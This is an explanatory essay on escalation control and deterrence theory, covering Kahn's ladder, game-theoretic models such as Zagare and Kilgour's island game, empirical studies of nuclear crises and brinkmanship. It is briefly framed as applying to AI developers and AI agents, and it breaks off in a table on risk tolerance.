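# Escalation control and deterrence among AI developers and AI agents

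## What it means to control a dispute's escalation

Escalation is a step that makes a dispute more intense, or that widens it to new means, places or parties. Escalation control is the ability to decide how far a dispute goes, including the ability to stop it. Strategists have argued about it since the early nuclear age, mostly with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, because states may threaten a rival's AI project, companies race one another, and AI systems increasingly act on their own. In all of these cases, the question is whether one side's escalation control keeps the peace or only leads the rival to move the fighting to a lower level, another place or another kind of attack.

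Some theorists doubt that anyone can control a dispute's escalation. According to *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare 2007), one school in the older literature treats escalation as a half-automatic process that runs largely outside human control, so that small fights spiral into unlimited ones. Others, including the American strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, treat it as a choice in which each side weighs what it gains by escalating against the chance that the other will escalate further. The basic vocabulary of escalation comes from this second group.

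### A quarrel between two companies

Suppose a company called Harrow sells accounting software, and a smaller firm, Linden, sells a payroll program that plugs into it. Harrow is thinking of copying Linden's program and selling the copy, and Linden writes that it will sue if Harrow does. The letter is an attempt at deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose by it. If Harrow is already selling its copy and Linden threatens to sue unless Harrow withdraws it, Linden is attempting compellence, which means using a threat to make the other side do something or stop something already under way. Harrow can comply with the first threat by doing nothing, but to comply with the second it has to reverse itself in front of its customers.

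Linden has other ways to deter Harrow besides a lawsuit. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which makes an act more harmful to whoever commits it, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. Linden's lawsuit would be punishment, while scrambling its file format so that Harrow's copy could not read customers' old records would be denial. The study also includes rewarding restraint as a strategy, which Linden could do by offering Harrow a cheap licence.

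The letter's effect depends on whether Harrow believes it. A credible threat is one that its maker would prefer to carry out, or could not avoid carrying out, if the other side defied it. Resolve is how much loss or risk a side will accept before giving way, which for Linden's owners might mean how many months of legal fees they will pay. Harrow does not know that number and must estimate it from the letter and what it knows of Linden's finances and temper.

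### Reasoning from the last move

Game theory makes credibility precise. A game describes a situation by listing the players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff from every possible outcome. Here Harrow moves first and either copies the program or leaves it alone. If Harrow copies, Linden either sues or lets it pass. Payoffs are in millions of dollars, measured relative to the current situation. If Harrow copies and Linden lets it pass, Harrow gains 3 and Linden loses 3. If Linden sues, Harrow loses 2 overall and Linden, which has a small legal budget, loses 5.

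Backward induction solves the game by starting at the last move and working towards the first. Once the copy is on sale, Linden loses 3 by letting it pass and 5 by suing, so it does not sue. Harrow can work this out in advance, so it copies and gains 3 rather than nothing. The letter fails to deter Harrow because its threat is not credible.

If Linden had a stronger patent, a lawsuit would leave it only 1 worse off, and it would sue. Harrow would then have to choose between losing 2 and losing nothing, so it would leave the program alone. Linden's willingness to sue would determine the outcome even though no lawsuit took place.

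In a third possibility, Linden would certainly sue, but Harrow earns so much from the copy that it comes out ahead anyway. Linden's threat is then not what the political scientist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, calls capable. A threat is capable only if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than if that side had never acted. The table sets out the three versions, with Harrow's payoff first in each pair.

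| Version | Harrow does not copy | Harrow copies, Linden lets it pass | Harrow copies, Linden sues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit ruinous for Linden | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | −2, −5 | Harrow copies, no lawsuit |
| Lawsuit cheap for Linden | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | −2, −1 | Harrow does not copy |
| Lawsuit cheap for Linden, harmless to Harrow | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | 1, −1 | Harrow copies, Linden sues |

Zagare concludes that deterrence always fails without a capable threat, but that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient. The claim about credibility makes sense once the dispute has a third move. Suppose that after Linden sues, Harrow can either withdraw the copy or fight the case to the end, and that both firms consider a fight to the end the worst outcome. Harrow would then withdraw. Linden foresees this and sues, although it would rather give way than go through a full trial. Harrow foresees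 the suit and never copies, so deterrence holds even though neither firm is willing to fight to the end. If Harrow would rather fight than withdraw, Linden gives way and deterrence fails. Deterrence can thus depend as much on the nature of the challenger's threat as on the defender's.

All of this assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. If either side does not, a solution has to specify what the players believe about each other as well as what they do, as Slantchev (2014) explains in lecture notes on an escalation game of this kind.

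### Kahn's ladder

A lawsuit between two firms has few steps, but Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes a dispute as a ladder with 44 rungs, each a recognisable level of severity. The lowest is a crisis that neither side takes quite seriously. Kahn called the highest spasm war, in which a nation "fires its total arsenal" at the enemy, as The Harvard Crimson (1965) put it in its review. The rungs fall into seven groups, divided by six thresholds. The table follows the copy of Kahn's text in Baloogan Campaign's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*.

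| Group | Rungs | One of its rungs | What opens the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations | A disagreement turns into a show of crisis |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force | One side "rocks the boat" |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war | People begin to believe that nuclear war could happen |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | A local nuclear strike as a warning | Open, deliberate use of nuclear weapons |
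| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Destroying property in an evacuated city | A strike on the rival's homeland |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Hunting down missiles and submarines over weeks | General war against military targets |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm war | Deliberate attack on cities |

On Kahn's escalation ladder, rung 7 is legal harassment and rung 8 is violence through clandestine or unattributed channels. On rung 13, a side retaliates in a different theatre from the main fight, which raises the overall stakes while keeping each act fairly low on the ladder. Kahn also held that the remote possibility of a nuclear exchange influences what states do in disputes where nobody has yet fired a shot.

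Kahn's escalation ladder has well-known faults. More than half of its rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons, and Lo, Ng and Lo, in *Reconstructing the Ladder*, point out that Kahn left no place for a border skirmish or a disinformation campaign and never explained how rungs appear or disappear. The order of the rungs is also uncertain. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, asks whether a Russian cyberattack on the American electricity grid ranks above or below missile strikes on bases in Europe, and the two governments seem unlikely to agree on an answer.

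RAND adds that a threshold exists only in the minds of the people involved. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one target only because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. This was inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation. Escalation can also be accidental, when something happens that nobody ordered. The ladder metaphor hides both kinds because, as RAND notes, "you cannot fall up a ladder". RAND prefers the image of crossing a steep ravine face with the worst outcome at the bottom.

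### Dominance without control

The term escalation dominance also comes from Kahn. He defined it as a capacity that lets a side, other things being equal, "enjoy marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder" (quoted in Miles 2018, *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*). A side can therefore be ahead on one part of the ladder and behind on another. Later writers broadened the idea and shifted its focus from what a side has to what its rival thinks. Fitzsimmons describes a superiority so marked, over a range of rungs, that the rival always sees further escalation as a losing bet. In simple terms, a side has escalation dominance when its rival expects to do worse by climbing to the next rung than by giving way. Weapons and money then matter only through the rival's estimate of them, so an advantage that the rival doubts or overlooks does not deter it.

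The dominant side does not necessarily control the dispute. Suppose Harrow can answer a lawsuit by giving its payroll program away. Harrow would survive a price war and Linden would not, so Harrow dominates that rung. But Linden may skip that rung by complaining to a competition regulator, whose investigation neither firm could then call off, or by publishing embarrassing letters from Harrow's managers. An angry employee may also leak customer data without orders from anyone. In each case the dispute escalates further than Harrow wanted, and Harrow cannot stop it by being stronger in a price war.

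Linden may also escalate as a gamble. Miles warns that an opponent who accepts risk can escalate in the hope that the stronger side will concede rather than accept the losses needed to win. Under the strict definition, a rival who takes that gamble was never dominated, because it did not expect to do worse by escalating. The definition therefore still holds, but nobody can be sure who has escalation dominance until the rival has chosen whether to escalate.

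Desperation can also drive escalation. According to a Georgetown Security Studies Review article on Kahn's theory, a side is especially likely to escalate further when its existence is threatened or it is losing at the present level. An advantage at one level can therefore push the rival to a higher one. Miles gives the example of Russian leaders who believe the United States would win a conventional war, and so have a reason to turn to nuclear weapons, where Russia competes better. Even a side with no advantage at all can use Schelling's brinkmanship, which means raising a shared risk of disaster until one side gives way.

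For such reasons RAND judges true escalation dominance "rarely attainable" in any challenging confrontation, and more useful as an aspiration than as a policy goal. The study arose from a 2004 Air Force war game in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both players and controllers. Miles, who worked on deterrence policy under two US administrations, is more favourable to dominance where it is feasible, which in his view means against minor nuclear powers. But even he reports meeting no official who believed that a nuclear conflict was sure to stay limited. He treats dominance as one way of attempting control and flexible response as the alternative, which means having enough options at various levels to leave the rival unsure that escalating would bring victory.

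Two rivals can also control escalation when neither dominates, because both may be able to stop even though only one can be clearly superior on a given rung. Lo and colleagues report that agreements since 1996 have restricted the use of firearms on the disputed Himalayan border, and that Chinese and Indian soldiers who carry guns have mostly fought there with their hands, improvised weapons and sometimes stones. Neither army needs superiority to keep the dispute at that level, but each needs to hold back its own soldiers and believe that the other will do the same.

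### A heuristic or a theorem

Writers on strategy often use the term "escalation dominance", but people trained in game theory often don't recognize it. The term was common in commentary on the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* (May 2026), Omar AlUbaydli, research director of the Bahraini think tank Derasat, objected that it sounds more technical than it is. A formal game specifies its players, strategies and payoffs, and uses a defined notion of equilibrium to predict the outcome. He argues that escalation dominance has no standard mathematical form or agreed method of measurement. He defines it qualitatively, as a side's ability at each level of escalation to inflict greater losses, withstand retaliation better, or credibly threaten a further step that the opponent cannot match without disproportionate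 loss. He still finds the idea useful, and gives the example of Vietnam, where the United States had far more military power than the North but lacked escalation dominance.

AlUbaydli overstates his case when he adds that academic papers do not contain the term because it developed in a neighbouring discipline. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) devotes a section to it within a formal model, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, in which two sides can fight at either of two levels. There the term corresponds to a particular set of assumptions about the players' preferences. AlUbaydli's claim that no single definition is agreed on is better supported. Kahn's definition concerns advantages over a stretch of many rungs, while the formal one concerns what two players prefer when there is a single threshold. Kahn probably would not have minded that his definition was informal, since the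 preface to his book, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009), gives its purpose as creating "propaedeutic and heuristic" methods, meaning introductory ones and rules of thumb.

The more awkward complaint, from RAND, is that calling a side dominant adds nothing to what one must already know to apply the label. This counts against the formal version too, because the modeller has to specify the preferences. The model is useful for checking the reasoning that follows. Three steps of backward induction showed that Linden can deter Harrow with a threat it would rather not carry out, which intuition would not have revealed. A claim that some state or company "has escalation dominance" is worth examining once it specifies the rival, the next rung, and what the rival would rather do than escalate.

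### States, companies and AI agents

The players in a game need not be governments. Zagare and Kilgour say that their models, with suitable changes, may fit disputes between non-state actors, organised groups or individuals. Three kinds of player matter for AI.

States might fight over who first builds AI strong enough to give a lasting military or economic lead, and such a dispute could escalate from espionage to sabotage to strikes on data centres. AI developers, the companies or state projects that build leading AI models, compete for customers, engineers and computing power. They may also quarrel over safety limits that each would keep only if its rivals did. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on its own to complete a task, and several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system. Agents might compete for computing time, a budget, better terms in a deal between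 the people they represent, or, in simulations, territory.

Backward induction requires each player to estimate the other's preferences, which is hardest when the other is an AI agent. Harrow can read Linden's accounts and ask around about its owners, and governments keep files on one another's leaders. An AI agent's response to a rival's defiance depends on its training and instructions, and a small change in either may make it drop a threat it would otherwise carry out.

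## The case that control over escalation prevents fighting

A state that expects to lose at every higher level of a dispute has little reason to start at the lowest one. Supporters of escalation dominance therefore argue that it should discourage the first hostile act and, if the rival acts anyway, persuade the rival to stop early, because escalating would only add to its losses. In 1980 the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne wrote that American forces must deny the Soviet Union "any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict", as Fitzsimmons quotes them. They insisted on every level because a rival that can win at even one has a reason to take the dispute there.

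Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tries to reconcile the value of nuclear superiority with Schelling's brinkmanship, in which the side that cares more should win however many weapons the other has. He argues that the side with the larger nuclear arsenal can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one before giving way. Superiority therefore adds to resolve, and a rival that understands the balance should back down sooner or avoid the crisis altogether.

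Advocates can also point to how governments behave. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites Green, Long, Lieber and Press, who argue that states have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages, which would be a waste of money if the balance had no effect. But governments may be wrong to think the balance matters.

### A dispute with two levels

One can check the argument with Zagare and Kilgour's Asymmetric Escalation Game, which has two levels of fighting. Suppose one player, Challenger, wants a small island that the other, Defender, holds. Challenger moves first and either leaves things as they are or lands troops. If troops land, Defender can concede the island, respond in kind by fighting on it, or escalate by bombing bases on Challenger's mainland.

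Challenger then moves again. If Defender has kept the fight on the island, Challenger can keep it there too or become the first to bomb the other's mainland. If Defender has already escalated, Challenger can give way or escalate in turn, which brings all-out conflict. If Challenger escalated first, Defender makes one more move, choosing between giving way and all-out conflict. The table gives a set of payoffs. For now, only the order of each player's numbers matters.

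| Outcome | How the players get there | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Challenger does not land | 2 | 4 |
| Defender concedes | Defender gives up the island at once | 5 | 1 |
| Limited conflict | Both fight only on the island | 3 | 2 |
| Defender wins by escalating | Defender escalates, Challenger gives way | 1 | 3 |
| Challenger wins by escalating | Challenger escalates, Defender gives way | 4 | 0 |
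| All-out conflict | Both escalate | 0 | 0.5 |

The game can be solved by working backward from Defender's last choice. If Challenger has escalated first, Defender gets 0 by giving way and 0.5 by fighting on, so it fights on. Challenger therefore does not escalate a limited conflict, since doing so would reduce its payoff from 3 to 0. If Defender escalates first, Challenger gets 1 by giving way and 0 by fighting on, so it gives way. After a landing, Defender therefore gets 1 if it concedes, 2 if it fights on the island and 3 if it escalates, so it escalates. Challenger foresees this and never lands, because landing would give it 1 and it already has 2.

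Challenger stays at home even though a limited conflict would have given it 3, more than the status quo. Defender's troops on the island would not have been enough to deter it. The prospect of bombing deters it, so the bombing never happens.

### Who wins, and whether anyone fights

The result depends on what each side would do at the highest level of escalation. In the base game, Defender would fight all-out rather than give way and Challenger would not, so Defender has escalation dominance. A small change in payoffs can reverse either side's choice. Lowering Defender's payoff from all-out conflict to −0.5 makes Defender unwilling to fight all-out, and lowering Challenger's payoff from giving way to −1 makes Challenger willing to.

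| Who would fight all-out rather than give way | Defender's best reply to a landing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defender only | Escalate | Status quo |
| Neither | Escalate | Status quo |
| Both | Fight on the island | Limited conflict |
| Challenger only | Concede | Challenger takes the island |

When only one side would fight to the end, that side gets its way without fighting. Zagare reached a similar conclusion in *Dynamics of escalation* (1990), where he linked two deterrence games so that a standoff in the first led into the second. He analysed them with the theory of moves, a variant of game theory in which players look ahead from an existing position through each other's possible replies. In every case the player with escalation dominance "wins". He also found that deterrence is stable when neither player has a credible threat in the second game, but found no such pattern when both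 do.

A dominant Defender preserves the status quo, however, while a dominant Challenger overturns it by making the other side give in. Supporters of escalation dominance usually assume that the dominant power is content with the status quo. Zagare (1992), in *NATO, Rational Escalation and Flexible Response*, extended the analysis to three stages and concluded that escalation dominance at any stage is "usually destabilizing". His model uses games of mutual deterrence, in which, by his later definition, each side would like to upset the status quo if it could. A side with an advantage therefore has both the motive and the means to do so. In the model, peace held when both sides had credible threats at all three stages.

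*Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare's later book with Kilgour, gives more support to dominance because, in the game tabulated above, only one player has a reason to attack. According to Zagare's summary of one result, deterrence should prevail if Challenger would not fight at the top level, whatever Defender's threats are like. The first two rows of the table fit this result. In the second row, though, neither side would fight all-out, and Defender prevails only because the order of moves lets it escalate first. The game does not let Challenger open the dispute by bombing the mainland, which would give Challenger that advantage instead.

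The third row is awkward for supporters of dominance. Once Challenger would rather fight on than give way, Defender can no longer expect to win by escalating, so it fights on the island, and Challenger gets the limited conflict it wanted. The numbers can change this way when the two sides have very different stakes. Fitzsimmons gives the example of Taiwan, where Chinese leaders might believe that their regime's survival depends on winning, while American interests are more abstract. Giving way would then be far worse for China than for the United States, and American military superiority might not make up the difference. Strategists call this pattern, in which safety at the highest level of conflict makes fighting at lower levels more likely, the stability–instability paradox.

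Kilgour and Zagare mostly assume that Challenger prefers the status quo to a limited conflict, and even to winning by escalating, so it regrets starting if Defender resists at all. If each side also knows the other's preferences, no fighting occurs in any of the eight combinations of resolute and irresolute players. Either Challenger stays out or Defender concedes at once. The status quo survives if Challenger would not fight at the top level, or if Defender would fight at both levels.

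They acknowledge that limited wars do happen when Challenger wants one, and give the example of 1866. Austria's threat to resist was not painful enough to deter Prussia, which expected to win quickly. But France's threat to defend Austria's integrity appears to have been credible and painful, and it limited the war. Bismarck offered Austria generous terms after his decisive victory, against the advice of the Prussian general staff.

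### When Challenger is unsure

So far, Challenger has known exactly what Defender would do. Now suppose it cannot tell whether it faces the Defender in the table or a more cautious one, for whom winning by bombing the mainland is worth only 1.5. The cautious Defender fights on the island, because that is worth 2.

Let *p* be the probability, in Challenger's eyes, that Defender will escalate. Landing troops then gives Challenger 1 with probability *p* and 3 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 3 − 2*p*. Staying out gives it 2. Challenger is deterred only when *p* is greater than one half, and at exactly one half it does not care either way. If Challenger thinks there is a 40 percent chance of escalation, it lands and expects 2.2. In general, *p* has to exceed

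(limited conflict − status quo) ÷ (limited conflict − giving way),

with all three payoffs being Challenger's. Defender can lower this threshold by making the limited conflict less rewarding. If fortifications on the island cut Challenger's payoff there from 3 to 2.5, a probability just above one third is enough. Defender can also make defeat more painful: if giving way after the bombing is worth 0.5 rather than 1, the threshold drops from 50 to 40 percent. But this second method has a limit. Once giving way is worth less than 0, Challenger would rather fight all-out, Defender loses its dominance, and the dispute moves to the third row of the table above. Supporters of dominance therefore need a rival that expects to lose badly but can still afford to lose.

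Kilgour and Zagare study a richer version in which each side is unsure of the other. In their numerical example, Challenger gets 100 if Defender concedes, 60 from the status quo and 40 from a limited conflict. Suppose there is an even chance that Defender would rather fight at the lower level than concede, and Defender thinks Challenger very likely to fight all-out. Defender then does not dare to escalate first. Starting the dispute is worth 70 on average to Challenger, more than the status quo, so it does. If Defender fights back, escalating would be worth at most 35 on average to Challenger, less than the 40 it gets by stopping, so the conflict stays limited. With these payoffs, Challenger stays out only if the chance that Defender will fight back is at least two thirds.

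In this model, limited fighting starts when Challenger hopes for a concession and is surprised by resistance. Kilgour and Zagare see the same sequence in France's retreat from Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898 and in the end of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. On this reading, Defender would have avoided the fight by making its willingness to fight plainer, which supports those who want dominance to be obvious. The theory does not guarantee this, because the same payoffs and beliefs always allow between two and six equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which each player's plan is its best reply to the other's). Limited conflict never occurs in at least one of them, and the analysis does not determine which one the players will follow.

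A Defender might also remove the doubt by giving up its middle option, fighting on the island. Zagare and Kilgour (1993), in *Modeling 'Massive Retaliation'*, studied a Defender that can only concede or escalate, like the United States under President Eisenhower's policy of answering aggression with nuclear threats. In the island game, the cautious Defender would then escalate, because escalating is worth 1.5 to it and conceding only 1, so Challenger would stay out. The policy rules out limited wars, but a still more timid Defender, for whom escalating is worth less than 1, would give up the island.

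These models give little support to the view that deterrence requires superiority on every rung of the escalation ladder. In *Assessing Competing Defense Postures* (1995), Zagare and Kilgour found that weapons for fighting below the strategic level add little to the stability of deterrence, and that preparing to fight and win a war below that level never benefits Defender. In Zagare's three-stage analysis, too, the last stage best predicted whether the status quo would hold.

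The theory also does not favour ever larger arsenals. Zagare identifies two thresholds for how much a war would hurt the challenger. Below the first, the harm is too small to deter the challenger. Above the second, more destructive power adds nothing, and it can weaken a promise to defend an ally because the threat becomes too terrible for anyone to believe it would be carried out. He supports a minimum deterrent and opposes overkill. He agrees with supporters of dominance that unequal power can be very stable, especially when the stronger side is satisfied, whereas classical deterrence theorists trusted parity. The political scientist Robert Jervis made a version of Zagare's point earlier, observing that theories predicting aggression from unequal power cannot explain why the United States has not conquered Canada in the past hundred years.

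### Whether superior states win crises

Kroenig tested his theory in *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*. He analysed 52 crisis dyads (pairs of opposing nuclear-armed states), using data on the size of each side's arsenal and its means of delivering weapons. States with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

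That is a very large effect from a small set of cases, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. The article version used a probit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of an outcome. It controlled for conventional military strength, the stakes of the crisis and whether a state had a second-strike capability (nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate). Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reran the analysis with other reasonable models and ways of coding the cases. They call the original finding "extremely unrobust" and conclude that the evidence does not support a link between superiority and success. In their analysis, an assured second-strike capability mattered instead. A state can have that with fewer weapons than its rival, so their result fits Zagare's minimum deterrent better than a race to build more weapons.

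Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another, but Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, asked whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's demands more effective. They assembled more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, each backed by military force. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed, even after they adjusted for the possibility that states choose carefully when to make threats. They explain that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them as punishment would harm the state that did so. Their later book finds that nuclear-armed states are less successful at coercion than states without nuclear weapons, which Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-15*, list among the book's most striking findings.

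Counting successful threats is a doubtful way to measure power, though, because strong states may demand more. A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an invented example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and targets accept half of the demands in each group. The success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much. Nuclear weapons may also work without anyone mentioning them. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, Sechser and Fuhrmann quote Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's view that possessing the weapons helps states even when they do not "use" them. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data can still be used to test this, since an unspoken nuclear advantage should also help nuclear states' ordinary demands succeed.

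Sechser and Fuhrmann's study also concerns compellence, while the argument that dominance prevents fighting is about deterrence. They accept that nuclear weapons may have coercive value as a deterrent. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Stimson Center, 2026), Ruiz and Preble accuse supporters of superiority of blurring this distinction by treating weapons meant to prevent catastrophe as a way to extract concessions. If Ruiz and Preble are right, neither Kroenig's crisis victories nor Sechser and Fuhrmann's failed threats are good evidence about whether superiority keeps the peace.

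The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it is to tell which advantage mattered. Ruiz and Preble say that President Kennedy came out of the crisis regarding nuclear superiority as worthless. Zagare attributes the settlement to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's belief that the United States was ready to remove the missiles by force if necessary. Both can be true, because American forces had a large conventional advantage so close to home that Khrushchev could expect to lose on the next rung regardless of the nuclear balance. The crisis is therefore better evidence for dominance on a particular rung than for overall superiority.

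### The crises that never happen

All these studies examine only disputes that had already begun, which is a particular problem for the claim that dominance prevents fighting. In the island game, a Challenger that puts *p* above one half never lands, so it would never appear in a list of crises. Suppose 100 states consider challenging a Defender with the base payoffs. Eighty judge that Defender is 80 percent likely to escalate, and stay out. The other twenty correctly put the chance at 40 percent, and land. Defender escalates and wins in about eight of those cases. A count of crises would show the dominant side prevailing only 40 percent of the time, although its threat had deterred four out of five potential challengers.

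*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* relies mainly on this selection effect to explain why superiority is associated with victory in crises between states with similar arsenals but brings no advantage when the arsenals are very unequal. A vastly weaker state will normally give in before a crisis starts, because it risks annihilation. It holds out only if giving in also threatens its existence, and a state in that position will run extraordinary risks. The vastly weaker states that end up in crises are therefore the ones least likely to be deterred by their opponent's superiority.

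Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that when both sides could have avoided a crisis, those that enter it are likely to be well matched in strength and commitment. The balance of forces therefore does not predict the outcome, and signals sent during the crisis decide it. Surprise threats are different because the target has no chance to back out in advance. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent and still expected a large advantage in destructive power to help. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that the statistics also conflict because nuclear crises do not all work by the same logic, so results depend on which cases researchers select and how they code them.

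Selection explains some of the figures that count against the argument for dominance, but it does not prove the argument. A crisis may also fail to happen because neither side wanted anything badly enough. Better evidence would measure how long peace lasts between pairs of states, whether or not a crisis occurs. The closest to this is a study by Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush, described by Zagare, of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. They reasoned that a settlement imposed by the winner leaves only one side wanting change and the other able to deter it, while a negotiated settlement leaves both sides deterring each other. Imposed settlements lasted longer, even after controlling for relative strength, shifts in power and how decisive the outcome had been. This supports the view that one-sided control keeps the peace, but the study concerns the prevention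 of a second fight, and the winners had usually gained that control by winning the first.

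## The case that control only moves the fighting

Supporters of escalation dominance expect a rival that would lose a large war to avoid smaller attacks as well. Critics expect the rival to look for a fight in which that weakness doesn't matter. It may keep its attacks too small to justify a large war, or hurt the stronger side where bombers and missiles are of little use.

The stability–instability paradox is the best-known version of this objection. When two states can each absorb a nuclear strike and still destroy the attacker, neither expects a deliberate nuclear war, so each may feel safer starting a conventional one. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, credit the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart with stating the idea clearly in 1956 and the American political scientist Glenn Snyder with setting out its logic in 1965. American strategists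 feared that a safe nuclear balance would leave the Soviet Union confident enough to invade Western Europe. Many wanted to make the balance less safe, though they preferred to talk of "coupling" a European war to a global one. Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, wrote that the nuclear stalemate existed only in a strategic sense, not a tactical one. Robert Jervis went further in the 1980s and argued that escalation dominance made no sense once both sides could destroy each other.

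### Two changes to the island game

A small change to the island game is enough to start the fighting. In the base version, Challenger never lands because Defender would respond by bombing Challenger's mainland, and Challenger would then give way.

Suppose Challenger builds missiles that can survive a first blow, which raises its payoff from all-out conflict from 0 to 1.5. If Defender escalated, Challenger would now fight on rather than give way, as it would with very high stakes, so Defender keeps the fight on the island. Challenger lands because a limited conflict is worth 3 to it and staying at home is worth 2. It does not bomb first, because Defender would fight on and leave it with 1.5. Each side would now answer the other at the upper level, which makes that level stable and leads them to fight on the island.

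The other change leaves Defender dominant. Challenger's all-out payoff is 0 again, and Defender is again the cautious kind, for whom forcing Challenger back is worth only 1.5, perhaps because it would lose its allies and much of its trade if it bombed the mainland. Challenger would still give way if Defender bombed, but once Challenger is sure that Defender is the cautious kind, it lands.

| Version | Defender gets by conceding | By fighting on the island | By escalating | Result |
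|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 1 | 2 | 3 | Challenger stays at home |
| Challenger would match an escalation | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Limited conflict |
| Escalating costs Defender too much | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Limited conflict |

The two limited conflicts look the same from outside but need different remedies. If Challenger would match Defender's escalation, Defender could restore deterrence by making all-out conflict worse for Challenger. If Defender holds back because escalating would do it too much harm, more bombs don't help, because Challenger already expects to lose. Defender then needs a way to use its advantage that harms it less. Until it finds one, it can meet the full definition of escalation dominance and still face repeated small attacks.

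### Threats that leave something to chance

In the island game, fighting reaches the upper level only if a player decides to take it there. But Schelling thought that in a real crisis a commander may exceed his orders or a radar may give a false alarm, so any limited fight carries some chance of a large war that nobody chose.

Schelling also saw how a government could use that chance. A government that would be destroyed in a nuclear war cannot credibly threaten to start one, but it can credibly start something that might escalate beyond its control. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts how he explained it with two climbers roped together. Neither will jump off a cliff to win an argument, but one can step towards the edge, where the ground is loose, until the other gives in.

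Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, describe brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". A threat that works does no harm, however large it is, because it is never carried out. But threats can fail or be carried out by mistake, so a sensible government makes the smallest threat that will work. If its only weapon is enormous, it can reduce the threat by making it uncertain whether the weapon will be used. It has to arrange this uncertainty beforehand, for example by leaving the decision to local commanders or an automatic system, because it would never choose the disaster if it were still free to decide.

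Their example is the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted a massive air strike. But the CIA believed that some of the missiles were already operational, and Kennedy chose a blockade, which his advisers had favoured by 11 to 6. He had an advantage at the next level of escalation but thought it too dangerous to use. The blockade made a clash possible without Kennedy ordering one, and events soon went further than either leader wanted. Cuban gunners fired on American aircraft, and a missile brought down a U-2 spy plane. The Soviet leadership twice drafted orders allowing its commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, and twice cancelled them. Dixit and colleagues modelled the crisis with numbers drawn from the participants' estimates and found the risks of war "frighteningly high".

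The same kind of chance can be added to the island game by letting *q* be the probability that fighting on the island turns into all-out conflict by itself. In the version where Defender loses too much by escalating, Challenger gets 0 from all-out conflict, so its expected payoff from fighting on the island is 3(1 − *q*). Once *q* is above one third, this is less than the 2 it gets by staying at home. Defender would by then rather bomb than fight on the island, but Challenger gets only 1 if it is bombed, so it still does better by staying at home. The risk of all-out conflict therefore deters Challenger even though Defender would not have bombed it without that risk.

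No amount of shared risk deters the Challenger that would match an escalation. That Challenger gets 1.5 from all-out conflict, so landing is worth 3 − 1.5*q* to it, and *q* would have to be above two thirds to deter it. But Defender gets only 0.5 from all-out conflict, so fighting on the island is worth 2 − 1.5*q* to Defender, and it would rather concede when *q* is above two thirds. Challenger then gets the island without a fight.

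Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds the same split in a fuller model. The risk of nuclear escalation lets a defender manage with fewer troops when it relies on making war damaging for the challenger. But if it is doubtful that the defender will fight at all, the risk makes the defender less willing to fight, so it needs more troops to make resistance believable. Schram uses this to explain why the Eisenhower administration struggled to replace soldiers with nuclear weapons.

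### How much risk a side will run

Brinkmanship depends on how much risk each side will accept. Let *W* be a side's payoff from winning, *C* its payoff from conceding and *D* its payoff from disaster. If it holds on while the risk of disaster is *r*, and the other side then gives way, it can expect (1 − *r*)*W* + *rD*. Holding on is worthwhile as long as this is at least *C*, which means that *r* can be no larger than

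(*W* − *C*) ÷ (*W* − *D*).

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, uses this fraction as his definition of resolve.

| Win | Concede | Disaster | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
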